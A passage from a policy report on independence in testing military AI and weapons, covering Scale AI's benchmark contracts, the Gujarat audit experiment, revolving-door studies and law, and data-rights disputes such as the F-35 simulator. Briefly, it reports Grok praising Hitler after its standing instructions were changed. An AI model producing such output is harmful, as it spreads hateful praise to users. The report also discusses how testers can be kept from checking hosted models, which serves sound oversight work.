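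This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it gave Scale information its rivals may not have had and an interest in how benchmarks score refusals. A planner may count a refusal as a failure, while a military lawyer may sometimes prefer one to a confident wrong answer. Whoever writes the benchmark has to choose between these views, and Scale was selling a model designed to do well under one of them.

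In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology firms, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for military planning. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Thunderforge would help draft plans and run simulated wargames, first for the American headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. It would use language models from Scale and Microsoft. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that Scale was to provide both the AI agents and the test and evaluation capabilities.

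Three months later Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang left to join Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale, though it said this was already under way (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

The conflict-of-interest rules on impaired objectivity concern the risk of bias, so an official applying them would not need proof that Scale had slanted a benchmark, and the public accounts contain none. Under those rules, the 2024 contract raised a conflict from the first day, because Scale was helping to set the standard for its customers' products. The conflict was fairly mild at first. Scale worked for many competing developers, so it had little reason to favor one, though it had some reason to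 avoid a test that embarrassed them all. The conflict became more serious once Scale had a military model of its own.

Meta's investment probably had no effect on the original benchmarks, since the one-year contract would have ended about four months earlier unless CDAO extended it. The investment matters more for what Scale sells now. In September 2025 Scale won a Pentagon-wide agreement worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 CDAO raised the limit to $500 million. Any part of the Pentagon can order through the agreement without a new competition (Harris, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, 2026). The products include a platform for fine-tuning, testing, evaluating and deploying language models. CDAO pays part of the cost (Washington Technology, *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*, 2026).

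Government staff can do the testing under this agreement, which is better than leaving it to Scale. But they may be using Scale's platform and benchmarks to judge Scale's models or those of its part-owner. The agreement is an "other transaction", so the standard conflict-of-interest rules don't apply, and any safeguard has to be written into the contract.

Scale has defended its independence. Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote for the firm in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information, that Wang would have no part in daily operations, and that directors must step aside from decisions where they have a conflict. Axios reported in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) that Meta's shares carry no votes. Scale's interim chief executive said Meta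 had no preferential access to anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

These measures would help protect a rival's secrets. They would do much less to stop Scale from writing tests that suit its own models or Meta's, which it could do without seeing anyone's secrets. The Pentagon staff who helped write the questions and answers in 2024 were a more relevant safeguard. CDAO could add to it by keeping the holdout questions from Scale and having someone else score any model that Scale or Meta built. When Scale announced the 2024 contract, it did not say who would score its own models.

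Section 4171's ban on setting criteria would be stricter if it applied. Scale's fine-tuning for OpenAI or Meta would arguably count as development work once those firms sold the same models to the Pentagon.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Scale case shows a conflict but not how much difference it made. To measure that, someone would have to run the same evaluations under different terms of payment and compare the results with the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

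Since 1996 the state had required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

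The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
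- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants, which showed how accurate the ordinary audits were.

The audits were very inaccurate. For particles in the air, auditors reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

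The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent but did not end them. Of the new auditors' particle readings, 39 percent still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came mainly from the terms of the work rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

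Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70 percent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

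The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. They thought the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively estimated an extra cost of about $1,300 a plant and a benefit of about $7,300.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but no randomized comparison tested this.

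### What carries over to military AI

Random assignment is hard to copy in military testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. An American military service has one operational test agency, and few outside firms combine AI skills with security clearances. A military could still take the choice away from the supplier and the program manager by having an office outside the program pick the testers, draw a team at random from within the agency, or borrow one from another service. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit complex AI systems, but it would also give testers years to grow close to the supplier's engineers.

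A central pool is easier to arrange and would reverse the present American rule, under which each program pays for its own operational test. It would not work quite as it did in Gujarat, where the regulator bought nothing from the plants, because in defense the government is both the buyer and the nearest thing to a regulator. If officials who wanted the system controlled the pool, testers would still have reason to please them. A commercial tester that offended the Pentagon could not easily find another customer for military work.

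Back-checks look like the most useful part for AI, partly because software is easy to copy. A second team could run the same version of a vehicle detector on government video that neither the supplier nor the first team had seen. The second team would need to repeat only a sample of the tests, chosen without warning, so even a small group could check many programs. The supplier would have to give the government a fixed copy of the version under test, because otherwise an update could explain any difference between the two results.

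Checking one team's results against another's works well only when testers can agree on the right answer. Two honest teams counting the same trucks may get nearly the same total, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a language model's battle plan was good. In that case a mismatch would be weak evidence of bias, and paying testers for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with whoever did the checking. For planning tools, a back-check could at least confirm that the first team ran the tests it reported and applied its scoring rules consistently.

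The most encouraging result for armed forces with few qualified testers is that the same audit firms reported more truthfully under better terms. It also suggests that hiring a reputable firm is not enough. Duflo and colleagues note that each firm has more reason to protect its reputation where only a few compete, but that in the United States this has not reliably kept reports honest without oversight.

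The plants' response is also a reason for caution, because they cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. If a military fields AI systems whatever the tests find, better evaluators will produce better reports, but suppliers will have little reason to fix the faults reported.

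## Limiting job moves between evaluators and suppliers

Even if a neutral office picks and pays the testers, some of them will later want to work for the firms they test. People move between the Pentagon and its suppliers so often that Americans call the practice the revolving door. A tester may go easy on a firm she hopes to join, or try to influence her former colleagues once she works there. An official who came from industry may favor the firm he left. Researchers have often counted such moves but have much less often measured whether they change anyone's judgment.

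### Counting the moves

For GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008), auditors matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records. They found 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials working for 52 large suppliers in 2006, about 65 percent of them at seven firms. Most had held purchasing jobs, such as program manager or contracting officer. Another 414 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians.

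From questionnaires about a random sample of 125 people, GAO also estimated that at least 422 people could have been working on their former agency's contracts, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. The true numbers may be higher, because GAO drew its sample from names the firms supplied, and the firms had reported only 1,263 people, about half the number in the tax records. GAO found no violations, but it had not designed the survey to find any. The firms offered lawful explanations, such as that a waiting period had expired or that the person had no contact with the old agency.

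GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) gives a later count of 1,718 former officials at 14 large suppliers in 2019. Raytheon employed the most, 315, according to Losey's *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). The drop from 2,435 does not show that fewer officials were moving to suppliers, because GAO looked at far fewer firms the second time and drew on a pool of about 100,000 departed officials instead of 35,000.

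For *Brass Parachutes* (2018), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, searched the executives, directors and registered lobbyists of the 20 largest suppliers for people with government experience. It found 645 instances, including former members of Congress and their staff. The number of people was smaller because some lobbyists worked for several firms. Nearly 90 percent of the instances involved lobbyists, partly because registered lobbyists were one of the groups POGO searched. POGO said that the vast majority of the people it identified had broken no law.

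Starting from the officials gives different figures. *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, traced the later jobs of senior Pentagon officials. About a quarter worked for one of the 100 largest suppliers and about 2 percent for one of the top ten. Well under 1 percent were registered lobbyists for the top 100. Both sets of figures can be right, since a small share of a large number of retired officials can fill many lobbying jobs.

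None of these counts can show that a decision was biased. Some of the 2,435 officials may have joined firms they had judged harshly, and a tester who softened a report in the hope of a job may never have received an offer.

### Evidence that a future job changes decisions

To detect bias, a researcher needs many similar decisions by the same official, some about firms that later hired that person and some about firms that did not. The US patent office keeps records of such decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies more than a million patent applications. Examiners decide whether each invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. Within each technical unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner cannot easily choose a favored firm's best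 applications.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners who left also had grant rates 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which suggests they weren't simply joining firms whose work they already admired. They were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern. The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough sign of lower quality.

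This is good evidence that the prospect of a job makes some officials lenient, though they need not have struck a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data as a deal would.

The effect is smaller among credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), whose work Tabakovic and Wollmann summarize, found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf (2015) found about the same bias in another group of analysts, but also found that those who moved were more accurate overall than their colleagues. A rating agency that banned such moves might therefore have lost some of its best analysts.

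A rival theory, which economists call signaling, is that an official who wants a job in industry may work harder and judge more strictly to show future employers how good she is. The best support is evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that the law firms defending companies against the commission hired its harsher prosecutors. Studies of bank examiners have tended not to find capture either.

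Most researchers studying public purchasing have measured what firms gain after hiring an official, not whether the official favored them beforehand. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) uses records of the first job that every former Japanese civil servant took after leaving. Nonprofits with former officials as directors received more valuable government contracts, and their contracts showed accounting irregularities that comparable nonprofits' contracts did not. In other studies that Incerti reviews, Japanese firms that hired former infrastructure officials were more likely to win public contracts, but Brazilian medical firms that hired former officials charged the government lower prices.

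American evidence is mixed as well. ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) describes a study that found no systematic evidence that federal agency officials who became top executives had traded favors for the jobs, even among presidential appointees. The researchers conceded that an average could hide such trades, because only a few regulators may have the power to grant a favor worth an executive job. The economist Eliet-Doillet studied former officials at venture capital firms, which finance many AI start-ups. Start-ups in which such an official took a direct role won nearly $1 million more in federal awards, which she credits to the officials' skills rather than favors.

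### How far the evidence reaches testers

None of these studies covers people who test weapons or military software, and GAO's counts do not separate testers from other acquisition staff. The case for worrying about testers therefore depends mostly on how closely their work resembles that of the people studied.

Patent examiners are the closest match to government testers. Like many testers, they are technical specialists who judge a firm's product in detail and could earn more by joining the firms they deal with. They also have a lot of discretion, because their supervisors are busy and mostly approve what they decide. A military tester usually works in a team on a few systems, and DOT&E reviews the results for major programs, so it is harder to favor a firm unnoticed. But a tester may also spend years working alongside the supplier's engineers, while an examiner deals with firms mostly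 on paper.

Whether signaling or capture is more likely depends partly on who can see the work. A prosecutor shows her skill in open court, where many law firms can watch. A tester's report is often secret, and the supplier is one of the few outsiders who learn its contents. A rival firm that would value her skill at finding faults may never hear of her, while the supplier will know who held up its sale. AI firms do pay people to find faults in their own models, so some suppliers may want to hire the tester who found the worst ones. Capture still seems the greater risk when testing is secret, but this is only an inference from other professions. Testing it would require records linking individual testers to particular judgments and later jobs.

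### What American law allows

Three main sets of rules limit what former Pentagon officials may do. They cover different people and forbid different things.

Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code restricts how almost everyone who leaves federal service may represent a new employer to the government. A former official may never represent the firm to her old agency on a particular matter, such as a contract, that she worked on personally and substantially. For matters that were only under her responsibility in her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on its business for one year. The law does not stop anyone from taking a job or helping the new employer behind the scenes. In 2007 a retired admiral pleaded guilty to breaking the law after he signed his new employer's contract proposal and sent it to his former command during the one-year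 ban. The court gave him probation and a $15,000 fine, and the Navy threw out the firm's bid.

The one-year compensation ban in procurement law goes further, because it forbids accepting any compensation from the supplier. It applies to officials who held certain roles on a contract worth more than $10 million, mainly those who chose the supplier, ran the program or managed the contract. These officials may still join a division of the company that makes different products.

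The lobbying bans that Congress passed in 2017, at Senator McCain's urging, cover only the top ranks. Retired officers with three or more stars, and civilians of equal rank, may not lobby the Pentagon for two years. Roll Call's *Pentagon looks to undo parts of revolving door law* (2020) describes a one-year ban for one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents.

The computer vision specialist in the earlier example did not press the point when her team dropped the snow footage. Suppose she is a mid-ranking civilian who helped test the vehicle detector but had no part in choosing its supplier. The table shows what work she could do for that supplier, and how that would change if she had managed the program or been a three-star general in charge of it.

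| Job with the supplier | Test engineer | Program manager | Three-star general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the detector from inside the firm | At once | After one year | Usually at once |
| Speak to the Pentagon about the detector contract | Never | Never | After two years, or never if she worked on it herself |
| Lobby the Pentagon for new business | At once | After one year | After two years |

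The engineer could therefore leave and immediately start work on the same detector for the supplier. She could tell her new colleagues which kinds of footage worry the testers, as long as she disclosed no protected information and someone else spoke to the Pentagon. A later contract for an improved detector may count as a new matter, in which case she could speak to the Pentagon about it herself.

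Levine and colleagues list several purposes for such laws, including stopping former officials from exploiting their connections and keeping current officials loyal. Section 207 and the lobbying bans mostly serve the first purpose. In testing, the danger is mainly divided loyalty, since the harm occurs while the engineer still works for the government and wants the supplier to like her. The compensation ban addresses that more directly, but it usually doesn't cover people who only run tests.

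While still in their posts, Pentagon staff must also step aside from matters involving any firm with which they are seeking a job. Darleen Druyun went to prison for negotiating a job with a supplier while she was handling its tanker lease. The rule would cover an engineer who sent the supplier her résumé during the test, but not one who merely hoped to apply next year. Patent examiners were lenient toward nearby firms that never hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job can be enough to bias an evaluator.

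### Moves from industry into government

Officials who come from suppliers can also bring loyalties to their former employers. POGO names several officials who had worked for firms they would be buying from. President Obama banned lobbyists from joining agencies they had recently lobbied, then soon waived the rule so that William Lynn, a Raytheon lobbyist, could become deputy defense secretary. Patrick Shanahan moved from Boeing to the same post in 2017. He agreed to stay out of matters involving Boeing, and the Pentagon's Inspector General cleared him in 2019 of favoring the company.

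Investors seem to think that such appointments help the appointee's former firm. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, studied Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointees across six administrations and found that the share prices of firms with ties to them rose unusually when the appointments were announced. Investors may have expected better access, or simply a Pentagon that understood the firm's products, so the price rises are not evidence that any appointee did a favor.

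The Army has since created a role that executives can hold without leaving their firms. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising another AI firm, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army said they would not work on projects that could financially benefit them or their firms, and would not share information with their firms.

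Those terms work well enough for a contract that names Palantir or Meta, but they are harder to apply to general advice, which is what the Army wanted from the four. An executive who recommends that the Army buy large commercial models, or test them in shorter rounds, may sincerely believe it and may also be helping every firm like his own. The wider recusal rule for Pentagon staff has a similar limit. It bars them from matters in which a recent employer is a named party, so it doesn't cover a policy on how to test AI, which has no named parties.

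People from industry should still be able to work in testing, because someone who has built a vehicle detector knows where one is likely to fail, and the government has few such people. A recruit from a detector supplier could safely help test a different firm's radio. If she tested a rival's detector, though, her old employer might gain from a harsh verdict. An office would be wise to keep her away from competitors' products as well as her old employer's, at least while she still holds shares in the firm she left.

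### Longer bans, registers and pay

Congress could lengthen the waiting periods or extend them to more people. If testers favor firms that might hire them, delaying those hires should weaken the motive. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify such a rule. A ban on the jobs that suit examiners best could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

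Levine and colleagues examined whether the 2017 bans had harmed the Pentagon. They found no consistent sign in personnel data that the bans had made senior people leave sooner, though they could not tell from the data whether the best officers were the ones leaving. Their interviews gave stronger evidence that such rules make it harder to hire civilians for senior posts and for jobs that need specialized skills. Many interviewees were current or former officials with a personal interest in looser rules, but their accounts are plausible for AI, where specialists can easily find work elsewhere and government test offices are already losing staff.

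How many firms a ban covers probably matters more than how long it lasts. The leading AI developers now sell to the Pentagon, so a rule against joining any defense supplier would shut an AI engineer out of much of her profession. Congress could instead bar her only from joining the firm whose product she had tested, by adding lead testers to the existing one-year compensation ban. She might still be lenient to gain a reputation for being easy to work with, but this rule would remove the most direct motive for leniency while limiting her job options fairly little. It would limit them more in a narrow field with only two or three suppliers.

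A public register of former officials' new jobs would not bar anyone from taking one. If the engineer joined the supplier six months after the test, a reader of the register could ask for her work to be reviewed again. But reporting rules have a poor record in the United States. In the 1980s the law required many former Pentagon staff to report their jobs with suppliers, and GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found reports from only 1,450 of the 4,900 people who owed one. Congress repealed the requirement in 1995. Since 2008 certain officials have had to get a written ethics opinion before a supplier can pay them, and the Pentagon keeps the opinions in a database. POGO noted in 2018 that the Pentagon had never made the database public and that the Pentagon's Inspector General had called it incomplete.

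A better register would draw on tax records rather than rely on firms or individuals to come forward. GAO used tax records to find nearly twice as many former officials as the firms had reported, so the government already has most of the data. Since 2011, firms bidding for defense contracts have had to state that the former officials they employ are obeying the rules, but the Pentagon decided against requiring such statements throughout the contract.

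Better pay would make evaluators less tempted to leave for suppliers. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one who leaves with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. A raise might close much of that gap. The gap for AI engineers is probably too wide for any civil service pay scale to close, although a raise could keep people who already want to stay. Levine and colleagues found that senior officials' decisions to join or leave government depend more on a wish to serve and family circumstances than on ethics rules.

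Low pay can also make governments reluctant to limit job moves into industry. Incerti argues that Japanese ministries steer retiring officials into outside jobs because the promise of those jobs helps the ministries recruit at modest salaries. A defense ministry that recruits AI specialists by pointing to later careers in industry will likewise have reason to resist limits on those careers.

Rechecking testers' work may do as much as any of these measures. Patent examiners could be lenient partly because nobody looked closely at their decisions. With back-checks like those in Gujarat, a tester who skews her results risks being caught, so the prospect of a job with a supplier influences her less. Back-checks don't restrict job moves, but they require more testers.

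### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress reconsiders many of these rules in the annual defense authorization act. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the 2017 lobbying bans. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, the two-year ban would apply only to lobbying the particular service or office where the former official had worked, and the limit on behind-the-scenes help with lobbying would be removed. The request would also end the one-year lobbying ban on one- and two-star officers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*. Those officers would still be subject to section 207. The Senate rejected a similar request in 2020.

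The Pentagon argued that the present rules cut it off from former officials' expertise and may hurt recruitment and retention. Research supports the recruitment claim better than the retention claim. Critics replied that former officials already dodge waiting periods by working as consultants, and that the limit on behind-the-scenes work is vital for fair competition. Levine and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Pentagon read that limit as covering only work aimed at other agencies. If it still does, repeal would change less than either side implies. The Pentagon's request is also close to an alternative set out by Levine and colleagues, which would keep the two-year ban for the highest ranks and drop most of the rest.

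Other proposals would tighten the rules. POGO asked Congress to limit how long special government employees, who serve temporarily and often keep outside jobs, can hold their posts, and to publish a database of them. It also wanted to bar those who work for large contractors from communicating with agencies that do business with their employers, and to stop the government from awarding contracts to such employees, their close relatives or companies they control. The Senate committee's bill deals with a conflict of interest on the buyer's side: a military that owns part of a supplier gains when that supplier's product sells, and the military also employs the testers. The bill would limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and create a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

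The House passed its version of the bill on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a 50–46 vote. By September 18, according to POGO (2026), the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text, perhaps with only the Senate committee's bill to compare with the House's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still writing to both armed services committees about the bill in early October (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The lobbying provisions would affect generals and senior civilians. The Pentagon's proposal would leave a test engineer as free to join the supplier as she is now.

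## Securing access to the system, its data and its updates

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a supplier may still need the supplier's permission to do the work. The supplier may hold the only copy of the software, the records of how its engineers trained it, and the computers that run it. If it gives testers only what the contract requires, it can delay a test or leave them with results they can't check, without having to influence anyone.

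### What testers need and who controls it

| What testers need | What can go wrong without it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed copy of the exact version troops will use | Testers pass one version and troops get another | The supplier, unless the contract orders delivery |
| Raw outputs and logs | Testers see only a summary | Often the customer for the outputs, but the supplier for the logs of a system it hosts |
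| Information about the training data | Testers miss the conditions the system handles badly, or test it on examples it has already seen | The supplier, except for data the government provided |
| A test environment they run themselves | The supplier can watch or adjust the system during the test | Whoever built it |
| Test data the supplier has not seen | The software may have learned the answers | The government, until it sends the data to the supplier's computers |
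| The right to share results within the government | Another office buys the same fault | Whoever writes the license |

Testers need a system's raw outputs as well as summary results. A vehicle detector usually gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a military vehicle, and the supplier chooses the score at which an alarm goes off. With the raw scores, testers can work out how many targets the detector would find and how many false alarms it would raise at any setting, then predict how it would perform where targets are rare. They can't do that with a summary such as "95 percent accurate". Raw records would also let a second team restore clips that the first team dropped, such as those filmed in snow.

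In the United States, the government's rights to software written specially for the Pentagon depend by default on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it may use and share the software as it likes. If both sides paid, then for the first five years it may normally share the software with other firms only for government work. If the supplier paid for everything, the government may run the software but generally may not give it to another firm. Most AI products are commercial software, which comes with the supplier's ordinary license unless the buyer negotiates better terms. Some commercial licenses, notably for databases, have barred customers from publishing performance tests without the supplier's consent.

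These rules cover what the government may do with software it has, but they don't guarantee that it gets a copy. An army can have broad rights to a program and still not have the program itself, because the contract didn't require the firm to deliver it.

### The F-35 simulator

The operational test of the F-35 fighter needed a simulator because test ranges could not reproduce the newest air defenses in realistic numbers. The simulator needed a detailed model of the aircraft and its sensors, and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, had the knowledge to make one.

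The program office considered having the government develop the simulator, but in 2011 it gave the job to Lockheed. By late 2015 the simulator was far from ready. Testers had collected less than 10 percent of the flight data they had planned to check it against, and most of those data showed significant differences between the simulator and the real aircraft. DOT&E blamed both Lockheed and the program office. In September 2015, after Lockheed had sharply raised its price for finishing the simulator, the program office moved the work to a Navy-led government team, and the replacement was called the Joint Simulation Environment.

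DOT&E opposed the switch. It correctly predicted that the new simulator would not be ready for an operational test in 2018, and it pointed out that the government would still have to pay Lockheed to connect its model of the aircraft. The government's dependence on Lockheed's model soon caused problems.

The model became known as "F-35-in-a-box". In November 2019 the head of the F-35 program said that a dispute with Lockheed over the rights to nine algorithms had held up the first attempt to install it (Host 2019). Lockheed said it had paid the full cost of developing the algorithms. According to the contract appeals board's decision in *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company*, the Navy had accepted a narrow license on that basis, provided it could validate the claim. The two sides then disputed who had paid for the development.

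The dispute's effect on the schedule is less clear. Trimble and Bruno's *Ongoing Legal Dispute Caused 2.5-Year F-35 System Delay* attributes a delay of two and a half years to it. Lockheed later said the case was not delaying the simulator any further, according to Aviation Week's *Dispute Not Stalling F-35 Testing System, Lockheed Martin Says*, and Defense Daily reported the program's position that the tests did not need the nine algorithms. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. These accounts are compatible if the dispute delayed the work early on and other problems prolonged the delay.

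Testers finished the flying part of the F-35's operational test in June 2021, then waited more than two years for the simulator. They flew the last 64 trials in it in September 2023. The simulator trials made up the final 42 percent of the required missions. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 65 known deficiencies that remained in the simulator at that point, though DOT&E judged that the testing would still be adequate. DOT&E sent in its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month.

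By the time of the last trials, Lockheed had built more than 900 F-35s. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* had warned in 2022 that full-rate production was more than 10 years late, largely because of the simulator, and that the Pentagon was on course to buy about a third of its planned fleet before confirming that the aircraft met its requirements. Faults found after those purchases would cost more to fix. Because the Pentagon kept buying, holding back full-rate production put little pressure on Lockheed to help finish the test.

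The disagreement over rights continued after the test. Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator* (2023) reported that it threatened to keep the newest F-35 software out of a second simulator, which the Air Force was building for its own pilots. DOT&E also listed licensing problems among the reasons testers were late preparing the first simulator for newer versions of the aircraft. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced a settlement with Lockheed that April. It allowed the services to run the simulator at their own sites and let government programmers help maintain the aircraft's own software.

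In late 2015 DOT&E also had no F-35 reliability figures more recent than May, because the database that held them was Lockheed's and did not meet Pentagon security rules. Gilmore (2016), then DOT&E's director, told the Senate that the program office and the contractor were reluctant to let testers attack the live computer system that manages F-35 maintenance, for fear of disrupting it, and offered substitutes. The fear was reasonable, but a substitute may lack the connections through which an enemy would get in. Gilmore also reported that the 18 aircraft set aside for the operational test came from early production and needed extensive changes to match the version that the services would buy in bulk.

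The government settled the terms of access for the F-35 after it had committed itself to the aircraft, when only the supplier could provide the model. The same order of events can occur in AI purchases, though few will resemble the F-35 in having a single supplier and taking decades.

### How agencies buy AI

Agencies are making similar mistakes with AI on a smaller scale. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. Most were service contracts, under which the supplier keeps the software and provides its outputs. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with the officials who did the buying. Still, officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble with data rights and testing.

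Two purchases by the Federal Emergency Management Agency had contract problems that would also hamper a military tester. In one, the agency did not obtain the necessary rights when it awarded a contract for software that assessed storm damage from aerial images, so it could not share the outputs with other federal and state offices. In the other, the agency was short of time and used an existing contract. This limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the software after the award.

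The Pentagon also first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new tools quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They wrote more specific terms on data ownership into later contracts. Maven also gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their software before committing to larger purchases. Small contracts are a cheap way to get access, because a firm still competing for the main contract has a strong reason to cooperate.

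Price can also restrict access. One proposal for AI targeting software on the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle included a license fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal. At that price, licenses for even ten test vehicles would cost $3 million a year, not including the cost of testing.

Under guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, agencies that conduct independent evaluations should use test data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles what the system will meet in use. But GAO found that none of the four agencies required its staff to record what they had learned from AI purchases, so each new buyer could repeat the last one's mistakes. The Pentagon agreed to change this. It had also planned since 2022 to give buyers a toolkit with standard clauses on testing and data rights,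 but the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

### The frontier model contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four developers of general-purpose AI models. Its announcement (CDAO, 2025) described a "commercial-first approach" and plans to build AI agents for several kinds of military work, but did not mention testing.

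A reporter asked whether and how CDAO had vetted the four models before the awards. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the Pentagon would assess the models' opportunities and risks during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices". The official declined to add anything. The answer gave outsiders no way to tell whether CDAO had its own evidence or was relying on the developers'. It doesn't prove that nobody had tested the models, and assessing a prototype while building it is normal practice.

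Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, thought the official should have said plainly that CDAO would work with the firms on testing. He also wanted to know whether the firms had given the government their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. He said the government could do much more with the weights than it can by using the model. An Anthropic official told the reporter, "we do not share our model weights". The other three firms did not respond.

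Without the weights, testers can't rule out changes to a hosted model. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed to a recent example from xAI, one of the four suppliers. The company had changed the standing instructions that its model Grok receives with every user's request, and Grok then praised Adolf Hitler. Such a change doesn't alter the weights, so an evaluator who checked only the weights would have missed it.

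### A supplier-neutral test tool

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked industry to build them a common testing tool under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the tool should work with any firm's AI and score it against the government's criteria. An evaluation harness is software that feeds test questions to an AI system, then records and scores the answers. The tool would run on unclassified and classified networks, including on computers cut off from any outside network. It would simulate poor connections and carry out automated attacks on the system under test.

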